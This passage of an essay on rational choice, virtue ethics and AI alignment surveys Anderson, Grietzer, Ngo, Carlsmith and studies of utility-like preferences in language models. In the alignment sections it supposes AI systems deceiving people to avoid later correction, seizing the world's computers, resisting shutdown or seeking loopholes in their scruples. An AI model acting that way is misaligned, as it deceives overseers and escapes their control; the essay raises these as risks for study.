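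### Rational action as the expression of attitudes

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. They love their children, respect strangers, admire paintings and use tools. On her expressive theory, an action is rational if it adequately expresses reasonable attitudes towards the people and things that matter to the agent. Outcomes usually matter because of the people they affect, so getting a wheelchair to a patient is worthwhile because the patient is worth caring about.

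This helps explain the case of the nephew who secretly promised his dying aunt that he would repair a chapel organ. Paying for the repair respects the trust she placed in him, even if nobody benefits much. Anderson doesn't have to find a future result that explains the nephew's choice or add a term for keeping promises to his utility function.

Anderson can answer the objection that people could express the right attitudes without doing any good, such as by weeping on the riverbank while a child drowns. Anderson can say that caring about the child includes trying to save her in a way that might work. That seems right, but it doesn't tell a bystander how large a risk to take for a given chance of success.

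### Promoting honesty honestly

Peli Grietzer's essay *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026) develops MacIntyre's idea into a theory of rational choice. Grietzer claims that rational people don't have final goals, and that their actions are rational because they fit practices. He defines practices as networks of actions, dispositions to act, criteria for judging actions, and resources for acting. The parts of a practice develop and support one another, so actions that score well by its criteria tend to lead to more such actions.

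He begins with a puzzle about flourishing. Most people think a good life includes activities like mathematics, friendship and sport, and that people do these things for reasons. If a mathematician proves theorems only as a means to human flourishing, then proving theorems isn't itself part of flourishing, and it becomes hard to say what is. If she proves them only because proving is good in itself, her work is a kind of ritual, and it wouldn't matter whether it led to anything else. Mathematicians seem instead to try to do good mathematics now partly because it will help people do good mathematics later.

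Grietzer's main evidence is Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Tao wrote that the best work belongs to a larger story that leads to more good mathematics, and that work that is good in one way, such as being elegant, tends to lead to work that is good in others. A decision theorist could model Tao as having a utility function over mathematical achievements and a separate theory of what causes them. Grietzer finds this artificial because, in his view, leading to more good mathematics is part of what makes a piece of work good. He thinks the same idea explains why people defend quantum physics by pointing to the technology it made possible, without meaning that it is worth studying only for the technology.

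This account works only if the most excellent mathematics is roughly the mathematics that best promotes future excellence. Grietzer admits there are exceptions. If a billionaire promised $100 billion to mathematics on condition that Jacob Lurie, a leading mathematician, did some long division by hand, that long division would do the most to promote future excellence, even though it would be very dull mathematics.

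Honesty and kindness differ from mathematics in that a person can do almost anything honestly or kindly. But Grietzer thinks all three have the same structure, which he sums up as "promote x x-ingly". Someone devoted to kindness wants herself and other people to be kinder, and tries to bring this about by being kind.

He gives two reasons why this may work better than promoting a value by any means available. First, people are often wrong about what would be good for science, so it is safer for them to influence it through research that others can judge than through bribery and propaganda. This resembles Yudkowsky's argument that people who think they have found an exception to a moral rule are usually mistaken. Second, the means can replace the end. A government might set up a secret police force to protect democracy and reward the force for every enemy it finds, until it becomes a greater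 danger to democracy than those enemies.

### A lie that pays for itself

Suppose the clerk at the supply company wants to leave because his managers expect him to mislead people. A charity will hire him if he lies about his qualifications, and in his new job he could be open with everyone. The lie reduces his honesty by 5 units now and increases it by 20 later. A maximiser of honesty would lie, because he would end up 15 units ahead, but someone who promotes honesty honestly should refuse.

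Grietzer proposes a formula for such choices, which can be written as

$$U(a)=f(h_a)+g(H_a)$$

where $h_a$ is how honest the act $a$ is and $H_a$ is how much honesty the agent can expect in all his later actions if he does it. Both functions have an upper limit, and the limit on $g$ is tighter. Suppose the truth scores 0, the lie scores −5, and the later honesty can never add more than 4. Lying then comes to −1 at best, so the clerk tells the truth, and he would do the same if the lie won 20,000 units. But he would tell a smaller lie that cost only 1 unit if it won enough honesty later. Grietzer accepts this. If the limit on $g$ were 12 instead of 4, the clerk might tell the original lie as well.

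With the higher limit, his choice depends on how honest his life would otherwise be, because a function with a limit has to level off. If $g(H)=12H/(H+20)$, the same 20 units are worth very different amounts to different clerks:

| Later honesty if he tells the truth | Later honesty if he lies | Value of the increase | Does he lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 6.0 | yes |
| 20 | 40 | 2.0 | no |
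| 100 | 120 | 0.3 | no |

The clerk who lies is the one who would otherwise have no prospect of being honest later. One can sympathise with him, but it is odd for a theory of honesty to imply that people with worse prospects should lie more readily.

This is still maximisation, but of a function that counts the present act separately from what follows. It is not exactly maximisation under a constraint, because a constraint against lying would rule out the small lies too. In his notes, Grietzer grants that one can describe such people as maximising expected utility, although he thinks the function looks unnatural. He rejects something narrower, which he calls consequentialism, where an agent's ranking of complete histories of the world hardly depends on whether she performs the act she is considering. The clerk's ranking depends heavily on it. So the claim that rational people have no final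 goals means that they have no goals they would pursue by any means whatsoever. Most people could agree with that, and it is compatible with the minimal reading of utility.

Another problem is that the formula gives special weight to the present. If the interview is tomorrow, then today both the lie and the honesty it would make possible are in the future. Lying tomorrow would raise the clerk's total future honesty by 15 units, so today he hopes that he will lie. When tomorrow comes, he refuses. Someone who hopes to lie tomorrow doesn't seem very honest. Grietzer might avoid this by counting later honesty only if it comes about honestly, but he would need a different formula.

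A more general problem is that some vices spread the same way virtues do. Cruel people often make others cruel by treating them cruelly, and the executives' secrecy about the fraud gave their colleagues a reason to be secretive too. Grietzer concedes that some forms of "anti-excellence" can promote themselves. The structure he describes may therefore help explain why kindness lasts, but not why it is better than cruelty.

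### Preferences and AI alignment

Grietzer developed his theory with AI alignment in mind, the problem of getting AI systems to act according to human values. If people don't have final goals, engineers can't copy them into a machine. He also thinks it is dangerous to give a machine virtues in the form of goals. An AI that wanted to maximise its own future transparency might deceive people now to stop them from making it less transparent later, whereas an AI that promoted transparency in a transparent way would not.

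Grietzer is less certain how far a practice extends. A mathematician is doing mathematics when she writes a proof, but it isn't clear whether she still is when she takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines to help her concentrate. An AI mathematician might regard seizing the world's computers as part of its work. Grietzer answers that activities that support a practice need standards of their own, as a couple's therapist has standards that differ from those of the marriage, and that virtues such as kindness and honesty should govern all of them.

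Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, had already criticised the role of preferences in the field. They reject four common assumptions and suggest a replacement for each:

| Assumption | Replacement |
|---|---|
| People roughly maximise a utility function that represents their preferences | Model the values from which people construct their preferences |
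| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should too | Allow incomplete preferences, and reason about which preferences are acceptable |
| An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences | Hold it to the standards of its role, such as being a good assistant |
| An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences | Hold different systems to norms that the people concerned can agree on |

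They think a preference contains too little information. To judge whether an act is helpful, you have to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the act makes it easier. Knowing only that someone preferred one act to another doesn't tell you how she would judge a new case. They propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person evaluates her options by each of her values, weighs the values against each other where she can, and then decides. So the accountant could take one of her two job offers without having ranked them. Following Anderson, they think people often have no common scale for their values.

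On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, leaves hard choices to that person, and refuses to harm others on request. They argue that companies already train AI systems partly this way. The people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether the answers are helpful or harmless, not whether they personally like them.

Roles can also be corrupt. The accountant's managers thought her role was to keep quiet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that everyone concerned should have a say in the standards, including the patients who never got their wheelchairs. Their proposal is less radical than its title suggests, because they accept that a single scale works well for narrow tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are happy to trade quality against cost.

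In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common the preference-based approach is. Of the 94 papers they read on aligning AI with human values, 79 per cent did not define values, 82 per cent used preferences as a substitute for values, 87 per cent used utility maximisation, and 91 per cent did not specify whose values they meant.

These figures probably exaggerate how much the whole field depends on utility. The researchers began with four influential papers, most of them about training models on human feedback, then collected papers that cited them. Such training normally involves maximising a score, as Smart and colleagues point out. Some of their categories were also hard to apply. They classed 66 per cent of the papers as having a "thin" conception of values, meaning one with little social context, but pairs of readers agreed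 on this label only 53 per cent of the time.

Smart and colleagues also object that economic theory assumes people are entirely self-interested. The objection is fair only if utility is read as self-interest. Their point that so few papers say what values are seems more serious, since researchers can't tell from a mathematical method for learning values whether they have learned the right thing.

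### Virtues as a target for AI

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes in *Aligning to Virtues* (2026) that developers should give AI systems virtues such as integrity, kindness and dutifulness. He argues that an AI with goals for the world has a reason to gain power over people who disagree with it, one that follows fixed rules will be too strict in some situations and too permissive in others, and one that obeys its users will help them harm other people. He says he would prefer politicians with common-sense virtues to politicians of any of these three kinds.

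Ngo argues that virtues extend to new cases better than rules do. Honesty, for example, rules out misleading people as well as lying to them. An honest person is also harder to talk into a white lie than someone who judges each lie by its results. Ngo admits that virtues leave an AI more room for judgement, which makes it harder to tell whether training has worked.

He also thinks that people agree more about virtues than about other values. Several readers of his post doubted this. One asked what an AI with a sense of duty would have a duty to, since people have felt duty towards the best and the worst causes. Another warned that virtue words make it easy to redescribe a bad act as a good one, for example by calling aggression justice because the other side broke its word. That reader also pointed out that people can take virtues too far, as when courage becomes recklessness or humility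 becomes self-punishment. Aristotle would say that recklessness isn't courage, but an AI would still have to be able to tell them apart.

Ngo suggests finding the right virtues partly by relying on the cultures that produced the ones we have, and partly by working out the consequences of different virtues. So consequences still help decide which virtues to teach an AI, even if it isn't supposed to pursue those consequences directly. Another reader suggested giving an AI a utility function over its own virtues. This runs into Williams's objection that people of integrity think about what is at stake, such as nerve gas, rather than about their own integrity.

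In his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more limited case for something like virtue. He thinks that safe AI systems will need to reject certain acts, such as resisting being shut down, because of what those acts are, but can do so without sharing all our long-term goals. But he worries that a system with strong long-term goals of its own could look for the nearest strategy that its scruples don't forbid. The clerk who told the auditor only about the March deliveries used a strategy of this kind.

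### Utility-like preferences in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found evidence that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, increasingly have utility functions. If they do, it would be harder to argue that alignment researchers should stop thinking in those terms. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) recounts that earlier researchers had given models questionnaires designed for people, but the results changed with the language and the order of the questions. Mazeika and colleagues instead made 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and looked for utilities that fitted the choices.

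Because a model may choose differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The probability that a model chooses $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $x$ has an average utility of 1 and $y$ of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84 per cent of the time.

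Larger models fitted this pattern better. In the largest ones, preferences among three sampled outcomes were circular less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with a quarter of the time for random choices. Larger models also gave gambles utilities closer to the expected utility of their possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

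Smart and colleagues ask whether this should surprise anyone, given that developers train models with methods based on rational choice theory. It also matters whether the preferences hold up in new cases. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, the 16 model set-ups they tested passed in only 59.5 per cent of cases. Three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show that larger models didn't always do better, although giving models time to reason helped:

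| Version of GPT-5.4 | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is very strict, because the researchers asked each question twenty times and one choice in the wrong direction could be enough to fail. But in 77 per cent of cases the models reliably tended to choose better versions more often, and when they compared versions directly, they ranked them correctly about 97 per cent of the time. So they have something like preferences, but no single ranking fits all their choices exactly. The models tested were available by mid-2026, and newer ones may do better.

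Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences motivate models. They first reproduced the coherent rankings in seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Judges who didn't know the promised outcome preferred the texts written for highly ranked outcomes 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

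The models could have done better work, since urging them to try hard improved the results in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. They also wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful. They may not have believed in the sponsor. But if the rankings represented goals, one would expect them to affect how hard a model works, at least a little.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied a different use of these systems, in which a model estimates how much a particular person would pay for something. No single utility function fitted the estimates of the six models they tested, so an assistant that relied on such estimates could misrepresent even a person with coherent preferences.

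Even a perfect fit to the theory wouldn't show that later models' values are good. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Coherence would make such a preference easier to predict but no more acceptable, as with the coward who satisfies every axiom.

### How a virtuous agent would decide

Someone who wants results has a simple procedure for using her intelligence. She predicts what each act would lead to and picks the one with the best outcome. The better she predicts, the more she gets of whatever she wants. A similar procedure for being a loyal friend is hard to find. A programmer could list the situations a friend might face and write a response for each, but the list would never end, and the program would have no response to a situation that wasn't on it.

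Aristotle's answer is practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation requires, which includes predicting the consequences of one's acts. Prediction alone doesn't select an act. Grietzer's formula does, once somebody has scored each act for honesty. A critic will say that this scoring is the hard part, but the critic has to score outcomes, which isn't always easier. In chess, it makes sense to work backwards from winning because anyone who knows the rules can recognise a win, while good moves are hard to find. Honesty is often easier to judge in acts than in outcomes. Most people can tell whether the clerk's answer to the auditor is honest, but nobody can say how much honesty there will be in the world in ten years.

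Some honest behaviour is also hard to describe as pursuing a result. A nurse who records a patient's temperature should write down what the thermometer shows. If her goal were only that the chart match the patient, she could write down 37 degrees and then cool the patient to that temperature. A theorist can add that the chart must depend on the patient and not the reverse, but this requirement describes how she should record temperatures more than what she should achieve.

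Trade-offs are harder to avoid. One of Ngo's critics asked whether anyone would want the US aviation regulator run by an AI that was committed to honesty and fairness but didn't think hard about consequences. Another reader replied that an AI whose only goal was to prevent crashes would destroy every plane. Both have a point, but even a regulator with all the virtues has to decide how to spend her budget. Suppose she can afford one of two safety programmes. The first would lower the yearly chance of losing an airliner with 200 people on board by 0.1 percentage points. The second would lower the yearly chance of losing a light aircraft with two people on board by 5 percentage points. On average, the first would save 0.2 lives a year and the second 0.1, so she should probably choose the first. She couldn't work this out from honesty and kindness alone, although a conscientious regulator would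 do the sum.

MacIntyre could treat the calculation as part of doing her job well, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would allow a single scale for a task this narrow. Wedgwood goes further and applies expected values to the virtues themselves. The regulator needs something similar when her virtues conflict. Suppose an inspection finds a fault that is very unlikely to cause a crash. If she publishes the result, frightened travellers will drive instead, and more of them will die on the roads. She might publish if she expected one extra death, but probably not if she expected ten thousand. Even if she refuses to put honesty and lives on a common scale, she still has to decide how many deaths would be too many.
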